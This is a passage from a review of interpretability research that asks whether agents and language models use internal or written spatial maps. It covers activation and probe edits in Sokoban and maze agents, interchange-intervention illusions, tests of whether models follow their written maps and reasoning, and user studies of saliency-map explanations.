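The location of the cheese made a difference only in the cheese channels, as it should if those channels mark where the cheese is. But replacing these channels had most of its effect even when the cheese was in the same place, so they seem to carry other information too. Mini and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that the channels they picked may have an unusually large influence on the agent's actions.

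This is good evidence that the agent often goes somewhere because the network marks cheese there. But the researchers did not add or remove a wall in the network's activity, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent plans its route using an internal map of the maze's layout.

### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an 8 by 8 board. Each of the agent's three recurrent layers keeps 32 numbers for every square.

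For each square, a linear probe used the 32 numbers to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. A second probe predicted which side the agent would next step onto the square from. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The decoded map therefore shows the agent's plan as well as where things are.

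To edit the plan at square $(x,y)$, the researchers added the probe's vector $w_k$ for the desired prediction $k$ to the activity $g$ at that square:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent or box had gone that way. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates in percent, with the standard deviation over five probes or five random vectors of similar length.

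| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
| Box's path, probe vectors | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The box edits in layer 3 are better evidence than the edits with the highest success rates, because random vectors almost never worked as box edits in that layer. Where the success rates were highest, the five random vectors had a mean success rate of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9. This is possible only if at least one of them worked in well over half of the levels. Perhaps any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it.

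Another experiment is harder to explain as disruption. It used 200 other levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved none of them unless it had extra steps to compute before moving. When the researchers added the correct arrow to its plan, it solved levels it would otherwise have failed. In layer 2, adding arrows for the box worked no better than adding random vectors, but adding arrows for the agent's own path was very effective.

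The plan also responds to changes in the board. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route mid-game, the decoded arrows in their examples changed to a route around it. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the arrows changed in only some levels.

### Editing channels without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan in a closely related Sokoban agent can be read directly from its channels, without a probe. Many channels each represent a direction, and high activity at a square means that a box or the agent will move that way from there. The network's learned filters extend the planned routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative activity at obstacles stops the extension.

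The agent's three layers have 96 channels in total, and the researchers classed 59 as path channels. They erased what each channel had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute the channel's activity from the current observation, which keeps the activity closer to normal than permanently setting it to zero. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to the path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. To control for the difference in the number of channels, they repeated the test with 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

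They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take.

| What the researchers edited | Agent took the intended action |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, copied to all squares | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Channels for box and agent paths | 88.1% |
| Channels for box paths | 86.3% |
| Channels for agent paths | 53.2% |
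| Probe vectors for box paths | 82.5% |
| Probe vectors for agent paths | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least informative about planning because they come from channels that hold the action the agent is about to take. Changing those channels is almost the same as changing the output. The path channels are more informative because they represent moves further ahead.

The agent-path scores are low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. This lowered the scores for both kinds of edit, but the direct edits still worked 53.2% of the time, against 20.7% for the probe edits. A probe edit can therefore fail because the probe found a poor direction, rather than because the agent ignores its plan.

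Taufeeque and colleagues also tested their account on boards much larger than the 10 by 10 ones, the only size the agent had trained on. On these larger boards, the agent's long routes faded before they were complete. When the researchers strengthened the route-extending filters by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a 40 by 40 level. This is a single example, but only someone with a fairly detailed account of the mechanism would think of trying that change. The researchers also found path channels and route-extending filters in four other networks that they had trained separately.

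### Adding a passage to a written maze

Spies and colleagues trained transformers to solve mazes given as text, then edited the maze layout in the models' internal maps. Each maze is written as a list of connections between neighbouring squares, separated by semicolons, followed by a start and an end. The model then writes out the path. The two models they studied, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

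The first evidence came from attention maps. In the first layer, several heads attended from each semicolon to the coordinates just before it, apparently gathering each connection in one place. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these features represented particular connections. When the researchers replaced the heads' output at a semicolon with its average for mazes without that connection, the matching features responded, which supports this interpretation of the attention maps.

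The researchers added a passage in the maze by switching on its feature at every semicolon, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They then checked whether the models' paths fitted the edited maze. As a control, they passed the activity through the autoencoder without changing any feature, and the models behaved as before.

Adding passages worked better than removing them. In Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never did. The failed removals are not evidence about Stan's map, because the mazes with a passage to remove had more connections than any in its training data, and Stan couldn't solve inputs of that length even without an edit.

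Spies and colleagues think the models may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. A simpler possibility is that the removed connection is still written in the prompt, where later layers can attend to it again, whereas no text contradicts an added connection. Removing the feature and also blocking later layers from attending to the coordinates would test this.

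Earlier researchers tried to edit mazes in such models with linear probes and failed. Stan's activity represents each connection with two features, one specific to the connection and one shared by all semicolons. Editing along a probe's single direction would disturb both, which may explain why the earlier attempts failed.

### Exploration and shortest paths

The training task may affect whether a model forms a map that is worth editing. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models on paths through 4 by 4 grids. Every place had a random two-letter name that changed from grid to grid, and a path read like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef".

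The researchers trained one model to predict the next step of random walks. They trained a second to output the shortest path between two of 16 places, given a walk that visited each place once. They made a third by training the second further with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as input.

The exploration model predicted valid next steps on larger 5 by 5 grids 98.3% of the time. The first shortest-path model was perfect on its own task but scored 0% when the initial walk had any other length. It scored 3.6% on straight paths across a 5 by 5 grid, which are one step longer than any straight path it had trained on. The third model handled random walks and scored 42.2% on 5 by 5 grids overall. The shortest-path models had therefore learned rules that often failed outside their training conditions.

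To find the mechanism, the researchers gave the exploration model walks that formed a loop, such as north, west, south and then east, after which it had to name the starting place. At the input to a chosen layer, they set the activity at every direction word except the last to zero and left the place names unchanged. For loops of four or more steps, accuracy was almost zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% from layer 8 onwards. By then, the model had moved whatever it needed out of those words. A linear probe could also read each place's coordinates accurately at layer 8 ($R^2=0.93$).

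For a simple step there and back, the model needed the earlier direction words only in the first layer or two. Several heads in layer 1 attended to the previous place, which is enough to reverse the last move. The model relied on this when it had seen only a few steps and largely stopped doing so once it had seen about 30.

The shortest-path models recovered accuracy only gradually from layer to layer and depended on the direction words throughout. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models keep recalculating their position from the path instead of consulting a stable map. The comparison isn't quite even, because planning a whole path may need more information from the initial walk than completing a loop does. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not explained the mechanism behind the shortest-path models' failure.

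They made one edit that comes close to the decisive test. They took the output of layer 1's attention at the last direction word in one walk and copied it into another walk with a different direction. In 97.4% of trials, the model named the place that lay in the copied direction from its own current location. In 2.2%, it named the place from the other walk. (The paper gives the number of trials as both 1,000 and 100, but only 1,000 could produce 97.4%.)

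The copied activity worked like the instruction "go north", and the model combined it correctly with its own information about what was to the north. But the edit changed the instruction, not the map. A direct test of the map would move a place's coordinates at layer 8 and check whether the model named the neighbours of the new position. Without that experiment, the evidence for a general map consists of the model's success on new grids, the probe, and the finding that later layers no longer depend on the direction words.

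The paper also describes the coordinates as Cartesian, because the probe's two axes were nearly at right angles (cosine −0.04). This adds little evidence, because this size of GPT-2 uses 768-dimensional vectors, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04.

### Replacing part of an agent's memory

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) studies recurrent agents that see only the 3 by 3 block of squares around them in a 10 by 10 maze. When an agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact, and it usually takes shorter routes on later attempts.

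The researchers turned each route into a small picture and looked for the directions in the agent's 128-number memory that correlated most strongly with directions in the pictures. They call the best-correlated ones, up to ten in number, key dimensions. They then gave the agent memory from a run in which it already followed the best route, either intact or partly replaced by noise, and counted the steps it took to settle on a route.

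| Memory given to the agent | Most common time to settle |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary run) | About 250 steps |
| Complete memory from the best route | About 50 steps |
| Key dimensions kept, the rest random | About 50 steps |
| Key dimensions random, the rest kept | About 250 steps |

In the last two rows, a few key dimensions gave the agent the full benefit, while the far larger number of other dimensions gave it none. So the key dimensions carry information that the agent can use to do better in that maze.

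Li and Liu also say that performance "collapses" when they randomise the key dimensions, and they take this as proof that these dimensions drive navigation. But in their table, the agent only returns to its ordinary speed. An agent that starts with useless memory may simply explore the maze and learn the route again, as it normally does. To show that the agent needs these dimensions, the researchers would have to disrupt them after it has learned the route and find that this harms performance more than an equally large disruption elsewhere. They say that giving the agent random or weakly correlated dimensions for comparison produced negligible gains, but they report no figures.

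The controls also do not show that the information is a map. The researchers chose the key dimensions because they matched pictures of routes, and a stored sequence of turns could produce the same results. A better test would use two mazes that differ by one wall. If an agent in the open maze received memory from the blocked one and walked around a wall that wasn't there, the natural explanation would be that the memory represented the wall.

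### States the network never enters

An edit may create activity that never occurs in normal use, much like showing the agent an unfamiliar image. Bush and colleagues multiplied their vectors by different amounts and found that success fell when the edits were too weak or too strong. Editing more squares helped at low strength but hurt at high strength. They attribute the failures at high strength to abnormal activity.

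Copying activity from a real run avoids impossible values, but it can still create impossible combinations. If an experimenter copies the cheese's location from one maze into another, that location may be inside a wall. Copying too much can also make the current scene have little effect on what the agent does, as with the robot arm that replayed a recorded task.

### Dormant pathways

An edit can also redirect an agent as predicted even though the agent never uses the edited direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when an experimenter patches a single direction instead of a whole component. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the activity in two runs and $v$ a direction of length 1. Patching from run A into run B along $v$ gives

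$$a_B'=a_B+\big(v\cdot a_A-v\cdot a_B\big)\,v$$

Suppose $v$ is an equal mixture of two directions at right angles:

$$v=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}}+v_{\text{dormant}})$$

Activity along the disconnected direction differs between the runs, but no later part of the network uses it. The dormant direction has the same activity in both runs, though changing that activity would change the output.

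A robot might have two such numbers in its memory. The first is 2 when the charging station is on the right and −2 when it is on the left, and no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in normal use, but a positive value would make the robot turn right. The activity is therefore (2, 0) in run A and (−2, 0) in run B. Patching along the mixed direction changes (−2, 0) to (0, 2), and the robot turns right. It turns only because the edit has switched on the second number, but the experimenter could mistake this for evidence of having found the robot's map.

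Replacing both numbers reveals the mistake, because (2, 0) has no effect on the robot. Researchers can also split the direction into the part that later layers use and the part they don't, then patch each separately. If neither patch has an effect alone, the combined effect is suspect.

Makelov and colleagues found real cases in language models, including one in a layer that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be common in the feed-forward layers, and consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem. In another case, patching one direction did identify a feature that the model used, as further experiments confirmed.

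Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that reasonable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to how the earlier researchers trained and evaluated their patches, though they credit the earlier paper with advancing the field. The dispute is about how often the problem occurs and what to call it. The algebra still holds, so an experimenter who finds a direction by searching for whatever changes the output has to rule out that the effect comes through a dormant pathway.

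This risk is lower for the probe vectors in the Sokoban study. A probe is trained to predict the plan, not to affect the agent's actions, so it is unlikely to include a direction along which activity never varies.

### When another part compensates

An agent can also use a map and still ignore an edit to it. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues' finding that later parts of a language model can take over when an experimenter disables an earlier one. A second copy of the same information can also compensate for an edit. In the cheese maze, moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese somewhere else.

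This makes failed edits hard to interpret. For example, some edits to the map decoded from Arghal and colleagues' grid-world model didn't change the steps it took. The model may not have used that map, or it may have retrieved the layout from the prompt again. Editing several layers and the model's activity on the prompt together would help to separate these possibilities, but a larger edit is also more likely to produce activity the model has never had before.

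## Evidence from maps an agent is built to keep or asked to write

Researchers have to find a decoded map in the network's activity before they can edit it, and they may find the wrong thing. They don't have to search for a map that engineers built into an agent as a component, or one that a user asked a language model to write. Anyone can open these maps and change them. It is still uncertain whether such a map means what it appears to mean, and whether the agent acts on it.

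### A map trained only to be useful

Gupta, Tolani and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation*, built an agent that finds its way through office buildings it has never seen. The agent updates its map, a top-down grid with itself at the centre, at every step.

1. It shifts and rotates the old map to match its own last movement.
2. A convolutional network turns the current camera image into a new top-down estimate $f'_t$, with a confidence $c'_t$ for each cell.
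3. The agent averages the old and new values, weighted by confidence:

$$f_t=\frac{f_{t-1}c_{t-1}+f'_tc'_t}{c_{t-1}+c'_t},\qquad c_t=c_{t-1}+c'_t$$

If a cell held 0.8 with confidence 3 and the new view gives 0.2 with confidence 1, the result is 0.65 with confidence 4.

A planner then works on the grid by value iteration. It repeatedly sets the value of each cell to the best value available from a neighbouring cell, plus the reward for moving there:

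$$V(c)\leftarrow\max_{c'}\,[R(c,c')+V(c')]$$

High values spread outwards from the goal, and the agent moves towards higher values. Every step of the computation is differentiable, so Gupta and colleagues could train the mapper and planner together to copy the actions on shortest paths, without specifying what the map should contain.

Camera images can affect the agent's movements only through the map. As with an attention bottleneck, this guarantees that the agent relies on the map as a whole, but it doesn't determine what the cells mean. The mapper could learn to mark a certain kind of doorway with a pattern that makes the planner turn left, whatever lies behind the doorway.

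Gupta and colleagues had to train separate readout functions (probes) to see free space in the map. The readouts roughly matched the real layout and predicted free space behind doorways. In one example, the planner's values also changed when the agent discovered that a route was blocked. These checks are encouraging, but none altered the map. A direct test would set the map cells across an open corridor to the values they have when a wall is there, then check whether the agent takes a detour.

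Good navigation doesn't show that the map guides an agent's decisions, because an agent can do almost as well without a built-in map. With depth images, the agent with a map reached 89.3% of its goals, compared with 88.5% for an agent with an ordinary recurrent memory. The gap was larger with colour images, at 80.0% compared with 69.5%.

*Differentiable Spatial Planning using Transformers* (2021) trains the planner first and then trains a mapper through it to output an obstacle map. The planner has already learned a particular format for obstacles, which ties the map's cells more closely to their intended meaning. The map can still be wrong wherever a mistake doesn't change the planned route.

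### A map with ways around it

Parisotto and Salakhutdinov (2017), in *Neural Map*, designed a more general memory. It is also a grid, but the agent writes only to the cell for its current position. At each step it produces three vectors:

- a *global read*, in which a convolutional network summarises the whole map
- a *context read*, which is the output of an attention layer over all the cells
- a *write vector*, which the agent computes from its current view, the two reads and the old content of its cell, and then stores in that cell.

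The policy receives all three. Because the write vector depends on the current view, the agent can react to what it sees without using anything it stored earlier. For mazes in the video game Doom, the researchers also added a recurrent memory after the map, because agents without one got stuck at walls, turning left and right. An action in Doom may therefore come from the map, the current view or the recurrent memory.

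The map improved the agent's performance. In one task, a coloured indicator near the start of a maze showed which of two goals was correct. The best version of the agent solved 96.4% of new mazes, compared with 57.4% for a recurrent agent and 83.4% for an agent that could look back at its last 32 views. In an example episode, the context read's attention was high at the indicator's location when the agent saw the correct goal. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov conclude that the agent used this read to keep track of the indicator.

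This is an attention map laid over a cognitive map, and it has the weaknesses of both. An experimenter could replace the bright cell's content with content from a maze where the indicator had the other colour, and see whether the agent rejects the goal. Even if the agent didn't reject it, the map might still affect its decision, because each write vector draws on the two reads, so the agent can copy the indicator's colour into every cell it visits.

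Calling these grids "maps" also encourages people to read them too literally. For example, Parisotto and Salakhutdinov write that Gupta and colleagues force their map to predict free space, but Gupta and colleagues say the mapper may store anything useful.

### Asking a model to draw the room

A language model's written map is easier to read because it consists of names and coordinates. According to *Spatial-TTT* (2026), *Thinking in Space* (2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of over 5,000 questions about 288 indoor videos. The researchers prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, to place the objects from a video on a grid, then use this map to identify which object was closest to another.

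| Map the model used | 10 by 10 grid | 20 by 20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 46% |
| Its own | 56% | 54% |
| The true map | 66% | 78% |

Drawing a map improved the model's answers by 10 points, while asking it to think step by step lowered its average score on the benchmark. Every score in the table is a multiple of 2%, as it would be if the test had 50 questions. If it did, the 10-point gain represents only five more correct answers.

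The model placed adjacent objects within one grid unit of the right distance 64% of the time, and did much worse with objects further apart. The paper concludes that the model forms several local models of a space rather than a unified one. But a single map drawn to the wrong scale would give the same pattern. If the map makes every distance 25% too long, a true distance of 2 units is off by half a unit and counts as correct, while a true distance of 8 units is off by 2 units and counts as wrong.

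Later results on drawing maps are mixed. *FoR-SALE* (2025) had GPT-4o write a map before generating an image, which made the spatial relations in the image more accurate. Part of the gain came from more accurate object counts, so the map may have helped partly by listing the objects. Asking for a list of objects without positions would be a useful control for VSI-Bench too. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), which tests whether models recognise a scene from a new viewpoint, none of six prompts raised accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, and the best, a bird's-eye prompt, reached 23.8%. *World2Mind* (2026) reports gains on VSI-Bench of 7.3% for GPT-5.2 and 17.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, but it gave the models a mapping toolkit.

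### Theory of Space

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that explore for themselves. A model moves through three connected rooms containing 12 objects and receives observations as either text or images. It then answers questions about the layout, such as what it would see from an object's position. The researchers also ask it to write a map with each object's coordinates and facing direction.

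The map's correctness score is the average of three parts: positions, directions between pairs of objects, and facing. The position part is

$$\frac{K}{N}\,e^{-\text{RMSE}/L}$$

where the model has placed $K$ of the $N$ objects, RMSE is the typical size of its errors and $L$ is the typical size of the layout. A map with all 12 objects and errors half the size of the layout scores 0.61, and the same errors with only six objects listed score 0.30.

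| World and model | Map correctness | Score on questions | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 72.0% | 0.418 |
| Text, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.4% | 81.5% | 0.466 |
| Images, GPT-5.2 | 32.2% | 46.0% | 0.570 |
| Images, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1% | 57.3% | 0.645 |

When the researchers gave the models the true map, both models' scores rose to about 95% in both worlds. This shows that the map format contains enough information to answer the questions and that the models can use it, but not that they normally answer from a map of their own.

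The models scored slightly lower when they had to write their own map before answering. Zhang and colleagues infer that the written map is a "lossy compression" of a richer internal belief, but still a useful diagnostic. They may be right, but the models also had the record of their exploration available. They could have answered each question directly from the relevant observations, without having an internal map for the written one to compress. Writing a map would then only have added a step where they could make errors.

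Zhang and colleagues also moved or turned four objects after the first exploration and let the models look again. In the image world, GPT-5.2 gave turned objects the same facing as in its old map 68.9% of the time, compared with 5.5% in the text world. The researchers call this belief inertia. However, the models were poor at seeing which way an object faced, and a model that makes the same guess each time would get a high inertia score without remembering anything.

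### Good maps and good answers

Good maps and good answers would be correlated if the answers came from the maps, but also if both depended on how well the model had explored. A model that missed the lamp while exploring will leave it off the map and get questions about it wrong, even if it doesn't use the map to answer. Some scenes are also easier than others, which could produce the same correlation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish causation, and even the strongest accounts for only about 42% of the variation in scores.

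The same caution applies to written spatial reasoning. In *Trace, Verify, and Correct* (2026), a model answered 51.10% of questions correctly when the image supported all of its spatial claims, and 34.41% when the image contradicted at least one. Poor perception could explain both the false claims and the wrong answers.

Sometimes a model's actions clearly don't match what it states. *LASAR* (2026) asked navigation models spatial questions along the way. When the baseline model answered wrongly, it still reached its destination 57.3% of the time, so it can't have depended on those answers being right. The paper's own model reached its destination 35.2% of the time after wrong answers. This lower rate suggests that its answers and navigation are more closely linked, although the paper presents the result as more robust navigation despite errors.

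### Editing what the model wrote

The better test is to change the written map and see whether the answer changes to match. Suppose a robot's language model writes that the charging station is to the left of the door, then tells the robot to turn left. An experimenter stops the model after it writes the map, changes "left" to "right", and lets it continue with the same camera images. If the robot turns right, the written map can influence the robot's decision. This test needs the same controls as edits to hidden activity.

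If the robot still turns left, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may never use its written maps, or it may have relied on the images because the edited map contradicted them. Hiding the images after the model has written the map would remove the conflict, but the model would then have little else to use, so this test would show only that it can use the map.

Changing the form of a stored map is a weaker version of the test. In *Thinking on Maps*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) had agents explore street grids from 15 cities and varied how the agents stored what they saw. Storing it as a sequence or a graph substantially improved route planning. The agents' answers therefore depended on the stored record, but comparing formats doesn't show whether a false road in the record would have produced a false route.

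*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) made exact edits to written structures other than maps, in four tasks where a fixed rule turns the structure into the answer. In chemistry grading, for example, the model marks each rubric item true or false, and the grade is the weighted total, so flipping an item implies exactly one new grade. The study tested 12 models and counted how often the answer matched the model's own structure, and how often it matched both that structure and, after an edit, the edited one.

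| Task and structure | Qwen3-235B: original, both | Llama 3.1 70B: original, both |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading, rubric | 83%, 70% | 70%, 64% |
| Fact-checking, answers to sub-questions | 45%, 10% | 81%, 59% |
| Claims about a table, query | 66%, 56% | 47%, 35% |
| Predicting a program's output, step-by-step trace | 74%, 16% | 60%, 43% |

Qwen3-235B's traces looked like faithful explanations in 74% of cases, but in more than three quarters of those the answer did not follow the edit. The model could work out the output directly from the program. A model that can still see the room could bypass its written map in the same way. In chemistry grading, where the models did poorly without the rubric, the larger ones usually followed the edits.

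Some failures had a simpler cause. A model can rely on a rubric and still add up the marks wrongly. When Somov and colleagues had an external tool compute the answer from the structure, the gap largely disappeared. A planning program that reads a written map would likewise make the agent's decisions depend on the map.

The models also followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. Selection may partly explain this, since the corrected cases were ones the models had already got wrong and were probably harder.

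*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) applies related methods to spatial reasoning. It makes a model answer after each sentence of its reasoning to find where a correct answer becomes wrong, and it edits the model's claims about the scene. In some cases the model wrote a false spatial relation while a probe could still decode the true depth order from the model's internal activity. A model's written statement can therefore be less accurate than the information it has, and its answer can become wrong too.

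### Training an agent to act on its own reports

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, trained an agent to use its reports instead of testing whether it did. They object that an agent may not use the information a separately trained decoder finds, which is a familiar objection to probes. Changing the decoder's output also can't affect the agent, since the agent doesn't receive it. They call a report *correlationally faithful* if the agent's behaviour is consistent with it, and *causally faithful* if changing the report changes the behaviour to match.

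Their agent is in a simulated building with a middle room and four outer rooms. Each outer room has a duck, identical to the others except for a made-up tag such as "dax" or "plork", and the agent has to fetch the duck with a given tag. The tags usually stay in the same rooms between trials, so remembering their locations helps. At each step the agent reports its estimate of which room each tag is in, which amounts to a very small written map.

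Feeding the report back to the agent as an input was not enough. The report only repeated what was already in the agent's memory, so training gave the agent little reason to use it. Roy and colleagues therefore sometimes replaced the agent's memory $m_t$ with its memory from the start of the episode, $m_0$, but kept the latest report $z_t$:

$$m_{t+1}=f\big([x_{t+1},z_t],\,m_0\big)$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the next observation. The agent must now get the tags' locations from the report, because its memory of them is gone. The researchers tried three training goals for the agent after a reset: earning as much reward as possible, reconstructing the memory it would have had without the reset, and choosing the actions it would have chosen without the reset.

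To test the agents, the researchers inserted a report that put the requested duck in a random room and recorded whether the agent went there next. The false report had no effect with an ordinary decoder, and only a tiny effect when the report was fed back without the memory resets. All three versions of Causal Self-Talk made the agents much more likely to go to the false location. The effects were weaker when the reports were sentences, such as one naming the room a dax was in. With these reports, training for reward worked best, copying actions worked moderately well, and reconstructing the memory either failed or disrupted learning. Inserting true reports also guided the agents to more reward.

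Written maps usually lack this kind of evidence, but in these experiments an edit worked only if the researchers also reset the agent's memory. The results therefore show that an agent with no other information about the ducks will act on its report, but not that it does so in ordinary play, when its memory is intact and holds the same information. Roy and colleagues acknowledge the need for resets and suggest resetting to later points in the episode, so that agents learn to combine a report with what they remember.

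The researchers also trained the reports to match the ducks' true locations, not the agent's beliefs about them. In this task the beliefs mostly match the true locations, because the agent can report only what it has had a chance to learn. The two might differ if the agent had less training data or were in an unfamiliar building.

### Models that predict their own behaviour

With a similar aim, recent work trains language models to predict how they would respond to a changed prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) edits prompts, records whether each edit changes the model's behaviour, and uses the results as training data. After training, the models predicted the effects of edits much better. The improvement carried over to a different setting, in which the prompt contains a planted hint.

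A model could learn such predictions as fixed facts about its earlier behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests for this. Suppose a model originally answers A with a hint and B without it, and its training examples describe that behaviour. If it later answers B either way, the correct self-report is that removing the hint makes no difference. The paper reports that the explanations tracked the changed behaviour, even though the training examples stayed the same.

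These studies edit the prompt and check the report, so they don't test whether changing the report would change the behaviour, as Roy and colleagues did. A model could predict its own answers perfectly, as an outside observer might, without using the prediction to produce them. *CausalXRL* (2026), which learns a causal graph of an agent's behaviour after training, also leaves this kind of test to future work, in which experts would edit the graph and simulate how the policy would change.

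## Evidence from people who use the maps

User studies measure what people do with a map. Intervention tests don't measure this, so a map can pass all of them without helping the person looking at it, and a map that fails them can still be very persuasive. The better studies check whether a map helps people understand an agent and whether it makes them rely on the agent when the agent is wrong.

### What a user study can measure

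| Participants' task | Is there a right answer? | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action or name its goal | Yes | People can anticipate the agent |
| Spot a faulty agent | Yes | People can notice that fault |
| Choose the better of two agents | Yes | People can judge performance, perhaps without knowing how the agent works |
| Say how much they trust the agent | Only if researchers compare trust with how often the agent is right | People trust the agent as much as it deserves |
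| Say how satisfied they are with the explanation | No | People like the explanation |

Only the first three tasks test understanding directly, and they need a comparison group that sees the agent without the map, because people can learn a lot just by watching it play. The number of options also affects how to interpret a score. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) analyses one game with 4 possible actions, where a random guess is right 25% of the time, and another with 144, where it is right less than 1% of the time. Even a high score shows only that the map was useful, since a useful map may not be faithful to how the agent makes decisions.

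Many studies rely on ratings instead. Zuo and colleagues asked people whether VisionMask's maps matched their own understanding and seemed reasonable, which is close to the definition of plausibility. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave them enough information to understand a classifier's decision, but such ratings don't show whether they actually understood it.

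Towers, Du and colleagues compared ratings with performance in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or dying quickly. They showed 100 people moments from the game, each with an explanation, and asked which goal the agent had. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation.

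| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With saliency maps, people did no better than guessing, and the most common answer was wrong for every goal. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 23.9% of those were correct. People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how well they understood the other explanations too. They felt they understood the sentences almost as well as the videos, but gave about half as many correct answers with the sentences.

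The task put saliency maps at a disadvantage, because a SARFA map explains one action, while an agent's goal becomes apparent over a whole game. The videos showed the agent pursuing its goal. Towers and colleagues also had no group that saw the game without an explanation, so the maps may have misled people or just given them no information. None of this accounts for the mismatch between how well people thought they understood and how well they did.

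### Saliency and rewards in a strategy game

Saliency maps are better suited to predicting a single choice. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) gave this task to 124 people with no AI training. At each of 14 decision points, an agent in a simple strategy game had to attack one of four objects, such as an enemy fort or a friendly city. Participants predicted which object it would attack, then saw its choice and, depending on their group, an explanation.

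One group saw no explanations. A second saw saliency maps, made by changing an object's properties (for example, turning a friend into an enemy) and measuring the effect on the agent's expected reward. A third saw bar charts that split the expected reward into six types, such as damage to enemy forts. A fourth saw both the maps and the charts.

Afterwards, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none ($p=0.005$), but the groups with only one explanation did not. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen the reward bars scored higher than those who had not ($p=0.012$). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker ($p=0.086$).

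People may have learned different things from the two explanations. Of the 46 participants who said the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the reward bars. All eight who noticed that the agent was too cautious about harming its own side had also seen the bars. Of the 15 who mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps. This is only weak evidence that the maps helped people notice the change, because about half of all participants saw maps, and chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the maps about 15% of the time.

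Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. At three decision points, the group that saw both explanations was the least accurate and the group that saw neither was the most accurate. Some participants who saw both tried to take everything into account. Their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Anderson and colleagues told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison is easy to grasp but misleading, because the agent's network receives the whole board at once. The maps show which changes to the board would alter the agent's expected reward.

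### Choosing which moments to show

A saliency map explains one moment, so someone has to decide which moments people see. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, measured how much that decision matters compared with adding the map. (Huber also led the benchmark of masking methods for Atari agents.)

They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One learned from the normal score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants, recruited online, watched a video summary of each agent, made of five short clips. For about half of them, the clips came from random moments. The others saw clips chosen by an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which looks for moments when the choice of action matters most:

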